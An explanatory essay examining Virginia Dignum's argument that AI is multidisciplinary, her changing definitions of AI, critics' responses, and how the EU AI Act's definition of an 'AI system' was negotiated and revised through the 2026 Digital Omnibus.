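# Virginia Dignum on why AI is multidisciplinary and what counts as AI

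## The 2019 column and its case for involving other disciplines

*AI is multidisciplinary* is a four-page column by Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden. It appeared in the newsletter *AI Matters*, dated December 2019, and went online in February 2020. Dignum argues that artificial intelligence (AI) has become more than an engineering field, and that every discipline, from the humanities and social sciences to art and design, should help build it. In later texts she addressed two related disputes, over what the term "AI" means and which computer systems a law on AI should cover. The European Union has since adopted such a law, the AI Act, so companies and public offices now have to ask whether the software they use counts as AI.

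Dignum grew up in Portugal. In her first job, in 1986, she developed an AI system to help plan subsidised housing in Lisbon. She recalls in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI* that the system once proposed a house for a family that was already occupied by somebody else, and that the mistake taught her how much depends on reliable data. She later built expert systems and received a doctorate in AI from Utrecht University in 2004. She was a member of the High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to advise on AI, and she founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, with Catelijne Muller and Aimee van Wynsberghe. When she wrote the column, she was scientific director of WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI in the humanities and social sciences. Her book *The AI Paradox* came out in 2026.

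"Algorithm" is one of five terms that recur in Dignum's work. It means a set of precise rules for reaching a result, such as the steps of long multiplication. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the written version of a keynote, Dignum (2022) compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. She adds that a recipe doesn't turn into a pie by itself. The ingredients and the cook matter too, and an AI program's results also depend on its data and on the people who chose and trained it.

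In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples, so a person doesn't have to write every rule. For instance, a program that has processed many thousands of labelled photographs can label a cat in a new one. Symbolic AI works from facts and rules that people have written explicitly. Given "all cats are mammals" and "Tom is a cat", such a program derives that Tom is a mammal. An expert system is a symbolic AI program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a particular case. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, a text for a 1985–86 exhibition, describes hundreds or thousands of if–then rules drawn from conversations with experts. Programs at the exhibition could recommend a wine, diagnose a disease or bargain with a visitor over a box of strawberries.

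A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and institutions that build it, use it and are affected by it. In Lisbon, the system included the program, the housing records, the officials who worked with them and the families waiting for a home. Someone who checked only the program's rules could have found them correct and missed the fault that sent a family to an occupied house.

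### The argument of the column

Dignum begins by noting that AI can improve healthcare, help protect elephants from poachers and work out how to distribute broadband, but that people also worry about biased decisions, growing inequality, breaches of privacy and the future of work. She writes that technology alone cannot answer the questions behind these worries: what intelligence is, what makes a decision fair, how to balance individual and collective interests, and how automation will affect the labour market.

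Dignum grants that AI is software that people design, though the term is hard to define. But she argues that understanding or guiding its effects on society requires knowing more than the design. She concludes that the challenge is too large and too important "to be left to engineers alone", and then makes the much stronger claim that AI is "not any longer an engineering discipline".

Dignum writes that other fields are necessary to "better build, understand and use AI". Few engineers would dispute that these fields are needed to understand and use AI better. The claim that they are needed to build it better is more contentious, and she gives it the least support in the column.

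Her practical demand concerns teaching. Most courses in AI and robotics, she thinks, produce engineers with too narrow a view of their task, and she lists six things that engineering education should add:

1. how AI applications spread across socio-technical systems, and how complicated the dealings between people and artificial agents become;
2. what it means, worldwide, to have learning systems that act autonomously and organise themselves without a centre;
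3. step-by-step methods of design and development, and the unforeseen effects that single decisions have on a whole system, including on human rights, democracy and education;
4. what inclusion and diversity in design do to the process and to the result;
5. governance: who is competent and responsible, and how views differ on health, safety, risk, explanation and accountability;
6. the social, legal and economic models that underlie socio-technical systems.

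Dignum lists these as topics rather than courses, and does not say how many hours they need or what should be cut to make room for them. Only the third and fourth deal directly with how engineers design; the rest are mostly about the setting and the consequences. She also suggests that a broader curriculum could attract more women, reasoning that they have traditionally preferred the humanities and social subjects, but she offers no figures.

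Dignum also wants students of the humanities and social sciences to learn the theory and practice of AI, and law schools in particular to prepare their graduates for questions about regulating it. Sweden has since acted on this request. Umeå University's *WASP-ED to make Swedish universities at the forefront of AI education* describes a scheme to bring AI into the courses that train doctors, economists and teachers.

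Dignum also wants a mix of cultures, by which she means differences of education, religion and language. Her argument for this doesn't depend on gaps in engineers' knowledge, as her argument for involving other disciplines does. She argues that a technology designed without regard to cultural diversity shuts some people out of its benefits, and she treats access to those benefits as a universal right. In support, she quotes a 2018 paper on AI ethics that she co-wrote with Luciano Floridi and others.

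The column closes with WASP-HS as the example to follow. The Wallenberg foundations had already put large sums into technical research on AI through the WASP programme, and were now investing over SEK 660 million in WASP-HS, a sister programme for the humanities and social sciences. It was to run from 2019 to 2028 and pay for research projects, a national graduate school, new and visiting faculty and international partnerships. According to Linköping University's *WASP Humanities and Society at IEI and TEMA*, the plan included up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research groups and twelve visiting professors.

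WASP-HS has outgrown that plan. According to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*, the grant is SEK 765 million for 2019–2031. The programme has roughly 250 researchers and doctoral students, and its research school has about 100 doctoral students. Christofer Edling, a sociologist at Lund University, now directs it. The technical programme is still about five times as big. *Summer letter from WASP program director* (Loutfi, 2026) reports nearly 1,300 researchers and 488 active doctoral students.

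It is harder to establish what the humanities programme has achieved. The foundation lists its themes and some of its projects, including one on algorithms in the workplace and one on AI transparency and consumer trust. It does not give the number of theses or publications, or name any AI system that changed because of the research. The growth of WASP-HS shows that a rich funder found the argument persuasive, but not that the argument is correct.

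Two of Dignum's best-known positions are mostly absent from the column, and she argued for them in later texts. She mentions deep learning, a form of machine learning, as one of the things people mean by AI, but she does not argue at any length against equating AI with machine learning. She already held that view, since the slides of her talk *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) include the words "not just machine learning". She also does not discuss the EU's legal definition of AI in the column.

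### From the effects of AI to AI itself

Even if all of Dignum's premises are true, the column doesn't show that AI is itself multidisciplinary. Understanding a technology's effects can require many disciplines without the technology, or the science behind it, being multidisciplinary. Economists, doctors, town planners and judges can tell us a lot about cars, for example, but that doesn't make engine design a branch of town planning.

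Her best reply dates from February 2020, when the European Commission published a White Paper with its first plans for regulating AI. In *First analysis of the EU whitepaper on AI* (2020), Dignum, Muller and Theodorou object that the Commission treats bias as a defect of data. They argue that the design of any artefact is an accumulation of biased choices, from the inputs it considers to the goal it optimises. For example, the designers of a fraud detection system have to choose between finding as many potential fraudsters as possible and avoiding flagging innocent people.

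Some invented figures show why the choice is unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them are cheating. One setting of the program catches 90 cheats and wrongly flags 900 honest claimants. A stricter setting catches 60 cheats and wrongly flags 100. The first setting catches 30 more cheats but makes 800 more false accusations, so it is better only for someone who thinks a missed cheat is more than about 27 times as bad as a false accusation (800 divided by 30). Testing the program can't establish how bad one error is relative to the other, but an engineer who picks a setting takes a position on it, perhaps without noticing.

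This does put value judgements inside the design, whereas the comparison with cars left them outside. But it proves less than Dignum needs, for two reasons. First, engine designers also trade power against fumes, and since she and her co-authors speak of "any artefact", the point would make all engineering multidisciplinary, not just AI. Second, and more seriously, academic expertise does not settle value judgements. A sociologist can find out what a false accusation does to a family, and a lawyer can say what the statute allows, but neither is trained to decide whether the ratio should be 27 or 5. That looks like a job for an elected council, with the claimants present. The reply therefore makes a strong case for letting more people take part, but a weaker one for adding academic fields.

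Dignum has herself moved some way towards participation. In the 2022 keynote she describes AI as mostly a matter of who has the power to decide which decisions to automate, which data to use and which problems deserve attention. She complains that the availability of data now determines which problems get attention, so that a problem without data stops counting as a problem. Social scientists can document this, but correcting it takes somebody with authority.

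She restated the claim about knowledge in January 2026 in *Knowing only AI means not really knowing AI* (Dignum, 2026). The piece adapts a saying attributed to the Portuguese physician Abel Salazar, that those who know only medicine do not even know medicine. She writes that a person who knows only models, architectures and benchmarks may build systems that "function perfectly while failing the people they affect". This is a better reply to the comparison with cars than it first appears. An engineer can check on a test bench whether an engine runs, but whether a benefits system works depends on what happens to claimants, so the standard of success lies outside computer science. The argument applies best to systems that make decisions about people, and hardly at all to a program that searches for mathematical proofs.

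Others reach Dignum's conclusion by a different argument. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, proposes to see AI as a relationship between technology and humans in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour. On this definition, the study of human cognition is part of AI from the start, and nobody has to justify including it by pointing to AI's effects. The drawback is that the concept becomes very broad. Guest's examples include the abacus, compared with mental arithmetic, and the alarm clock, compared with the knocker-upper who was once paid to wake people for work.

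The words "any longer" are also questionable, because they suggest that AI was once a matter for engineers and has only recently stopped being one. Popovic's master's dissertation at the University of Sheffield, *The Relevance of the Social Sciences to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1986), already examined the need for a closer association between the social sciences and AI in the year Dignum started work in Lisbon. The difference by 2019 was that AI affected more people.

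Dignum cites no study in the column showing that mixed teams build better systems. In the keynote she refers to "growing evidence" that cognitive diversity improves decisions, again without a reference. A case from Amsterdam is discouraging. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros on a system for its welfare service, hired consultants, spoke to academic experts, audited the system extensively for bias and asked welfare recipients for feedback on the design. The system still failed, which shows that consultation on this scale does not guarantee success. But we cannot tell from one case, without a comparison, whether a narrower team would have done worse, and wide consultation may be worth having because it gives a city reasons to stop.

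Dignum also had a stake in the matter. She calls WASP-HS "of crucial importance for the future of AI" in a column that identifies her as its director. Her interest doesn't make her wrong, but the only institution she holds up as a model is her own. The same caution applies to Shah (2026), who makes a parallel case in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* as chief executive of the British Academy, the UK's national academy for those subjects. His more businesslike argument is that new technologies bring benefits only when they fit into human systems, and that they need public consent, which genetically modified food failed to win in Britain in the 1990s.

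### Beyond disciplines

By 2023 Dignum wanted more than the inclusion of other fields in AI research. In *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines*, Dignum, Casey and eighteen colleagues (2023) say that fields that adopt AI tools should be able to send their requirements and objections back to the people who develop them. Their boldest proposal is that reviewers of AI research should routinely ask authors to "justify why only one discipline was applied", which would put the burden of proof on those who use a single discipline. One line would be enough of an answer for a theorem about learning algorithms, but the question matters more for a system that ranks job applicants. Reviewers who ask it of everybody may soon get stock replies.

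The group concedes that such research is hard to judge. Researchers within a discipline assess work by its established methods, but those working between disciplines have to develop their methods as they go, and academic careers still depend on contributions to existing fields. The group would measure quality by the capacity to shape the conversation, engage stakeholders and contribute to change, as well as by publication statistics. These added measures are imperfect too, because research can shape a conversation and still be wrong.

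A year later, a smaller group of seven authors revised the paper as *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines* (Dignum, Casey and colleagues, 2024). They deliberately say "interdisciplinary" where the column had said "multidisciplinary", and they criticise the usual way of bringing fields together, which they call bridge building. They argue that it leaves the disciplines unchanged and that often one serves the other. Their example is the research on "ethical, legal and social issues" that grew up around the Human Genome Project, in which scientists did the science, and lawyers, ethicists and social scientists commented on it afterwards. They want an "agonistic" collaboration instead, in which each field contests the basic assumptions of the others and expects to change. The humanities would have to change too, since they have mostly treated intelligence as a property of humans.

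Their clearest example is a city that uses AI to manage its traffic lights and improve the flow, but overlooks the option of having fewer cars on the road. Here another discipline contributes a different problem to solve, which no refinement of the program would do. This is more convincing than anything in the column, but it is still only an example. Dignum and colleagues rest their case on their own "lived experience" of multidisciplinary work and report no comparison of projects.

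The 2024 paper is in tension with the column's closing praise for WASP-HS. The paper warns against "new exclusionary silos around the study of AI and society", but in 2019 Dignum had commended an "independent and parallel" programme for that study. The paper does not draw the connection. The two Wallenberg programmes do work together. Loutfi reports a growing number of joint calls and collaborations, and WASP's *New University Representatives* (2026) lists a joint conference with WASP-HS and the foundations' life-science programme. Still, giving the human side of AI a separate budget and graduate school resembles the division of labour that the paper criticises.

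Dignum calls for many disciplines again in *The AI Paradox*, which she builds around eight paradoxes about AI. The science writer Brian Clegg gave the book four stars for its ideas, but found it far stronger on the issues than on solutions, which rely on international bodies he thinks are incapable of much action. He quotes her call for "a critical, multidisciplinary perspective" and a balance of top-down and bottom-up strategies, and says this is not a practical roadmap.

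The objection is fair to that passage but a little hard on her work as a whole. Her six subjects for a curriculum and her standard question for reviewers are definite proposals, though only for universities. The most usable advice for a team building something is in the 2022 keynote, where Dignum recommends an approach called Design for Values. The team identifies the values at stake, decides how to deliberate about them (through algorithms, user control or regulation), and ties each value to formal requirements and concrete functions, keeping a record of who took part and how. In the fraud example, the team would record the ratio of 27 to 1 and who took part in choosing it, but this would not settle what the council should do when the auditors want 27 and the claimants want 5.

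## Saying what AI is

Dignum has described AI in several ways since 2019, always as broader than machine learning. None of these descriptions reliably separates AI from other software, and the 2020 description excludes the kind of program she started her career with.

Dignum writes that AI is becoming harder to define, and she does not define it in the column. She says the term can refer to a computational technology such as deep learning, a field of scientific research, or an autonomous entity that can sense and act. The column's title is easier to defend if "AI" means the field, because a field can draw on many disciplines in a way that a piece of software can't.

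By then the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Dignum, had published its own definition, first in *A definition of AI* (2018) and then in another version in April 2019. The 2019 version covers software, and possibly hardware, that humans design to pursue a complex goal. Such a system perceives its environment through data, interprets the data, reasons about them or otherwise processes them, and decides on the best action. It can use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model, and it can adapt by analysing how its earlier actions affected the environment.

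In February 2020, Dignum and colleagues complained that the Commission's new working definition, a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, fitted any software ever written. They described AI technology as software with four characteristics:

- it is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct control by a user;
- its results are statistical, which they explain as not linking cause and effect;
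- it is adaptable, changing its behaviour as it learns more about its context;
- it is interactive, so that it affects people and their surroundings and they affect it.

They added that an AI system also comprises the socio-technical system around the software.

Dignum dropped "statistical" in *What we need to talk about when we talk about AI*, an essay she wrote after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Borrowing from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, she defines AI as the discipline of developing computer systems that perceive their environment and reason about how best to act on it to achieve their goals, where the environment contains other agents like themselves. She draws three properties of AI systems from this definition: autonomy, adaptability and interactivity. An adaptable system learns from changes in its environment. An interactive system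 considers what other agents are doing and decides whether to cooperate or compete.

Dignum reused much of the essay the next year in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She keeps the three properties but replaces "autonomy" with "automation". She points out that a system that seems to run by itself depends on many people who collect, classify and maintain what it needs.

### Algorithms and machine learning

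Dignum first denies that AI is "the algorithm", and she supports this by comparing an algorithm to a recipe. AI uses algorithms, but so does every other computer program, so the word doesn't distinguish AI from other software. It also obscures where results come from. Two banks could train the same algorithm on different loan records and end up with programs that refuse loans to different people.

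Second, Dignum denies that AI is machine learning. She calls machine learning a subset of AI techniques that uses statistical methods to let computers perceive some characteristics of their environment. She lists other parts of the field, including planning, theorem proving, cognitive robotics and knowledge representation, which means putting facts into a form that a program can reason with. A basic satnav works without machine learning. It finds the shortest route by searching a map according to explicit rules, and it needs no training examples.

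Dignum was still making this point in July 2026, when she told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, in an interview that people now equate AI with language models and other generative systems. She said that methods based on rules, plans and causality are "not less AI", and she considers them more transparent and easier to regulate.

Dignum is right about the extent of the field, but her account of machine learning is too narrow, because learned programs do much more than perceive. They also choose moves in the board game Go, write software and prove theorems, and much of that work falls under what she assigns to planning and reasoning.

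In 2020, Dignum and her co-authors called for mixing data-driven and reasoning-based methods. That mixture now also exists, at least in mathematics. A language model can use what it learned from examples to write a proof, and Lean, a symbolic program, checks every step against explicit rules.

### An expert system as a test case

In the essay, Dignum says that the Lisbon housing program was an expert system for determining who was eligible. An ordinary expert system of this kind applies rules, such as that a family of five below a certain income qualifies. It uses no statistics and does not adapt, so it lacks two of the four characteristics on the 2020 list.

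This is hard to reconcile with a later part of the same article, where Dignum and colleagues object that the Commission, by treating data as essential to AI, leaves out expert systems, planning and knowledge representation. They also praise symbolic AI because it "can link cause to effect", the same trait that disqualifies it on their own list.

They may have meant the four characteristics to describe typical AI, so that a system could count as AI without having all of them. A company could then still escape the rules by calling its product "dumb" software, which is the flaw they criticised in the Commission's definition.

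Their explanation of "statistical" doesn't hold either. A randomised drug trial uses statistics to establish a cause. A rule in a medical expert system, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", goes from symptoms to disease and need not describe causes.

Dignum dropped the word in the essay, which removes the contradiction about cause and effect but solves only part of the problem. An expert system with fixed rules still fails on adaptability because it doesn't learn from changes in its environment. Interactivity adds a new difficulty, because Dignum counts theorem proving as a field of AI, yet a program that proves theorems has no other agents to cooperate or compete with.

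The later version can include expert systems and theorem provers because it defines a discipline. They count as steps towards the adaptive, interactive systems that the discipline aims at. But the definition can't be used to decide whether a particular program is AI. Dignum partly admits this, since she puts her own "definition" in quotation marks and says that it may help people who design AI systems but that regulation requires more.

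The High-Level Expert Group's wording handles the Lisbon program better, because it explicitly allows symbolic rules and makes adaptation optional. But it is vague about how complex a goal has to be, so a spreadsheet that reads in prices and picks the cheapest supplier might qualify.

### The people around the program

Looking at the whole socio-technical system can help find a fault or the person responsible, but it doesn't distinguish AI from other software, because all software in use has people around it. A payroll program, for example, has clerks who enter the hours, a manager who approves them and employees who can be underpaid if the calculation is wrong.

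Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, argues for a socio-technical definition of AI because he thinks the usual technical definitions neglect what AI is for. He notes that a light bulb keeps its purpose when a microchip replaces the tungsten filament. His definition combines how the system functions (it processes inputs, infers concepts and generates outputs), its purpose (to automate human labour or augment human intelligence), and people's expectations of its autonomy, which change over time.

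Only the first of these helps much in distinguishing AI from other technology. A pocket calculator also automates human labour, and people once expected very little of machines they now take for granted. Dahlke himself relies on "concept learning" to separate AI from older information technology.

Dahlke explains the idea with linear regression, a standard way of estimating how one quantity depends on others. Suppose an estate agent wants to predict house prices. She tells the program to use floor area and age, and it calculates how much each raises or lowers the price. The program cannot change which features it uses or how it combines them. A neural network can form its own features from the data, and for Dahlke this is the difference between learning concepts and fitting a model. He concedes that the distinction is not sharp, because some types of regression select their own variables.

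His criterion has the same problem as Dignum's list. He treats expert systems as a common application of symbolic AI, but they apply rules and facts that people have supplied and don't learn concepts. His definition of AI therefore excludes one of his own examples.

A relational view works better for classifying uses than for classifying machines. Guest, whose definition includes the abacus, distinguishes harmful displacement of human cognitive labour from beneficial enhancement and neutral replacement. The same translation program could enhance the work of one office and displace it in another. Dignum comes close to this view when she describes the artefact as a component of a socio-technical ecosystem, although she also titles a section "AI is a socio-technical system". The first wording is better because it lets us distinguish what the program contributed from what the people did.

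### The agreement and intelligence paradoxes

By 2026 Dignum had devoted a chapter of *The AI Paradox* to the difficulty of defining AI. Her "agreement paradox" is that the more we explore AI, the harder it becomes to agree on a definition. She also finds no consensus on the meaning of artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that matches human intelligence. Her earlier texts suggest that agreement is hard because people use one word for a technology, a field and an entity, and because the technology keeps changing, which would explain the difficulty without a paradox.

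The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She writes that John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal, to cover problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons. In her view, putting protein prediction, chess and translation under one label suggests that a single technology can handle them all.

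That is a good reason to be suspicious of the word in a sales pitch, but a weaker reason to stop using it. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and surgery, and the word is still useful. Dahlke defends such umbrella terms because they help scientists and the public discuss large-scale effects. Bender's complaint is also somewhat less convincing now that one language model can translate, write software and describe a photograph.

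Brian Clegg quotes the "intelligence paradox" from *The AI Paradox* as "AI is what AI cannot do". It resembles an old joke among computer scientists that a task requires intelligence until a machine performs it. Many people once thought that playing chess required intelligence, for example. The paradox describes these shifting expectations well, but it would be useless as a definition because no existing system could ever count as AI.

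Dignum writes in the book that AI, however we define it, is an artefact, and that because we build it "we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices". Tarnoff (2026), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, objects that people may not understand or control what they have made. We can open up a car and see how it works, but a language model learns to predict the next word through calculations so convoluted that even its makers can't say precisely why it produces a particular response. Dignum calls language models "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster", meaning that they piece together fragments of language without understanding them. Tarnoff replies that Mary Shelley's monster does think and feel, and that he kills his maker's wife and brother.

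Tarnoff is right about the sentence he quotes, which joins two separate claims. A company can be responsible for a model because it made and released it, much as an owner is responsible for a dog he can't fully control. But making a model doesn't by itself give the company control over how it behaves. Dignum made a more defensible claim in the Carnegie Council interview, where she said that people who build AI have options, "starting with the option of not building it". They have that kind of control even if nobody can predict what the finished model will do.

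### Ability and understanding

Dignum maintains in the book that language models are incapable of "actual comprehension". She and her colleagues made a similar point in 2020, writing that a deep learning system might recognise cats in pictures as accurately as people do and still have no understanding of what a cat is. They added that the system would have great difficulty describing a cat's properties and would be even less able to use its understanding of cats to understand dogs or chickens. In the 2022 paper, Dignum repeated the claim about understanding but left out the other two.

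The claims about ability are false of today's models. Language models are deep learning systems, and current ones can describe a cat's whiskers, claws and habits and explain how it differs from a chicken. The claims remain true of a program that only labels pictures, the example at hand in 2020, but the passage was about deep learning in general. Dignum and her co-authors mistook the limits of the deep learning systems of the time for limits of the method. This is a small version of the error she criticises when people equate AI with its latest form.

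The book runs the same risk. Tarnoff quotes it as listing "capacity for complex reasoning" among the things AI struggles with. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Both require complex reasoning by any ordinary standard.

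The same models still fail on much simpler tasks. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 of them on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly, their average fell to 85.8%.

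Chance alone would produce most of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The breakdown of errors is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 questions about images, also shows that models are consistently weak at tasks people find easy. Both tests are designed to find failures, so they are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

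In 2022, Dignum described machine learning as particularly efficient at perceiving images and text, but thought AI could approach analytical intelligence only for some simple tasks. The best models now have nearly the reverse strengths, proving difficult theorems but making perceptual mistakes such as miscounting mugs.

Her remark about dogs and chickens is still partly true, because models transfer what they learn less reliably than people do. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes AI as excellent at certain problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones, whereas a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. It quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

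Whether the models understand anything is a separate question that depends on what understanding means. If it means answering questions and handling new cases correctly, tests like these are evidence of it, and the best models understand a good deal. If it requires a life in which things matter to the one living it, no test score could establish it. Dignum leans towards the second view. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she says AI can replace tasks but "cannot replace being human", since people combine judgement and responsibility with lived experience.

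No benchmark can refute that claim, but it doesn't identify which tasks will remain beyond AI. In the book, Dignum compares expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. The comparison works if intelligence includes everything about being a living person, but it fails for reasoning because reasoning, like flying, is an ability that can improve.

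## Choosing what a law on AI should cover

Dignum's descriptions of AI leave it unclear whether many programs count as AI, including her own housing program from Lisbon. A law has to be more definite, because companies and public offices need to know which rules to follow. Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight, but only if the software counts as an "AI system". Otherwise the company will have none of these duties, even if its software rejects exactly the same people.

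The vast majority of AI systems face no additional obligations under the Act, writes Irina Orssich, who worked on it at the European Commission, in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). The heavy duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, and the Act bans a few uses outright. Trincado Castán (2024) argues in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that the Act's definition of AI also matters because other EU laws may borrow it. The Commission's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, borrowed it. A mistake in the definition could therefore spread to laws with quite different aims.

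Legislators have three ways to decide what to cover. One is to define AI by technique, with a list of methods such as machine learning. Developers know which methods they used, so they can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. But the list goes out of date as science advances. In the 2023 article *Future-proofing AI*, Dignum draws a lesson from the EU's rules on genetic modification. She cites a Commission study which found that the rules' limited ability to keep pace with science can cause legal uncertainty.

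A definition by properties describes how a system behaves, for instance that it works with some autonomy or adapts to what happens. It can cover methods nobody has invented yet. But autonomy and adaptiveness come in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough.

A law that regulates outcomes doesn't need to define AI. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person gets the same protection whether a neural network or a clerk made the decision. But such rules usually apply only after the harm has happened, and only if somebody notices it.

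Dignum rejects defining AI by technique. She has argued for defining it by its properties and for defining it by its outcomes, sometimes in the same text, although some systems fit only one of these definitions.

### From the White Paper to Article 3(1)

Dignum and colleagues complained that the definition in the 2020 White Paper covered all software and yet left out expert systems. These complaints don't fit together easily. An expert system, like other software, combines data, algorithms and computing power, so the definition covers it unless "data" means examples to learn from. The complaint about breadth is stronger.

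They also criticised the White Paper's test for high risk. With a few exceptions, the Commission wanted to require checks before sale only where both the sector and the use were risky. Dignum and colleagues pointed out that search engines, targeted advertising and film recommendations would probably escape these checks, because the Commission was likely to treat advertising, information and entertainment as low-risk sectors. A better definition of AI would not have changed this, since all three clearly use AI.

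In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, with a definition in two parts. An AI system was software that could pursue objectives set by people and generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its environment. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
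- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

The part about outputs resembles a 2019 OECD definition, which names no techniques. Recital 6 of the proposal, which *What is AI* quotes, also called for a definition based on "the key functional characteristics of the software". The Commission then added a list of techniques to its definition by properties. Trincado Castán thinks the list may have been an attempt to narrow the definition. If so, the last entry made the list too broad, because almost every program searches for something, optimises something or calculates a statistic.

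In *What we need to talk about when we talk about AI*, Dignum objected that organisations would evade the law "simply by classifying their applications differently". She feared that everybody would go on doing AI under other names.

Renaming a product would not have taken it outside Annex I, which classified software by how developers had built it. A product called "smart analytics" that used a neural network would still have counted as machine learning. Changing the method could have worked, but the list was so wide that companies had few other methods to switch to. Dignum's warning applies much better to a narrow list. If a law covered only machine learning, a bank could replace its neural network with a handwritten table of points and go on refusing loans to much the same people.

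Companies can also evade a law that defines AI by its properties. For example, a company can have an employee click "approve" after every recommendation and say that its system isn't autonomous. EU data protection law already has this problem because it gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision is fully automated. *AIA Q&A* (Muller and Schöppl, 2022), a paper for a hearing in the German parliament, reports numerous court cases about what counts as meaningful human intervention.

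Dignum made a better argument in 2022, when she wrote that the list would lead to "endless semantic debates". She thinks the line between AI and old-fashioned computing is blurry and irrelevant, since what matters is whether a system puts people, society or the environment at risk.

In *Draft AI Act*, Muller and Dignum recommended defining AI by the properties "that are relevant to be regulated". In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the national governments negotiate, proposed a compromise text. In *AIA in-depth*, ALLAI objected that this text still focused on techniques, and it proposed its own definition.

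The Czech presidency took over in July 2022, and its first draft limited AI to systems developed through machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. By September it had dropped the reference to Annex I. Muller and Schöppl welcomed this on behalf of ALLAI, saying that a focus on properties "avoids circumvention".

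They celebrated too early, because the text that the Council adopted in December 2022 moved two of the three entries from Annex I into the definition itself. It describes a system with elements of autonomy that infers how to achieve its objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". The Council dropped only the entry on statistics and optimisation, which helped the companies that found the definition too broad more than it helped ALLAI.

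Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'* reported in May 2022 that Parliament's negotiators wanted the broadest possible definition. The European Parliament (2023) adopted its position on 14 June 2023, defining AI as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and can, for explicit or implicit objectives, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence physical or virtual environments. This definition stays close to the OECD's wording and names no techniques. It is so broad that it arguably covers a digital thermostat.

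The final Article 3(1), which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, combines their versions. It keeps most of Parliament's wording and takes the idea of inference from the Council, so the system has to infer from its input how to generate outputs. It also adds that the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It names no techniques, so ALLAI got the kind of definition it had asked for, but this doesn't show that ALLAI or Dignum caused the change. Autonomy was already in the OECD's 2019 definition, before Dignum and her co-authors published their four characteristics.

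Article 3(1) also stayed the same in the first revision of the Act. The Commission proposed a simplifying law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the definition's 2024 wording unchanged. During the negotiations, CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, asked for an explicit mention of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, arguing that the Act didn't cover them. That is doubtful, because Article 3(1) already refers to autonomy and to decisions that can influence virtual environments, and it introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so the list isn't exhaustive.

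The final text of the Omnibus from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also moves machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's separate machinery rules. A recruitment program can therefore clearly count as AI today even though none of the high-risk duties apply to it yet.

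### The price of a broad definition

Many companies had objected to the breadth of the 2021 proposal. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that it would regulate a broad array of software at significant cost, and recommended a narrower definition. Seven national AI associations also objected to its breadth in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) finds the same fault in other countries' proposals and warns that some definitions affect work in mathematics, statistics and engineering.

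They had a point. A recruitment agency might rank applicants in a spreadsheet, using weights calculated from the records of past employees. Recruitment was on the Commission's high-risk list, and the calculation is a statistical method, so the spreadsheet could have needed much the same paperwork as a neural network. Trincado Castán cites estimates of compliance costs ranging from about €5,000 to €400,000, though their precision is disputed.

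Still, a broad definition of AI burdens the makers of ordinary software only where the law gives them duties. A word processor might have counted as AI under the 2021 proposal, but its maker would have had to change little.

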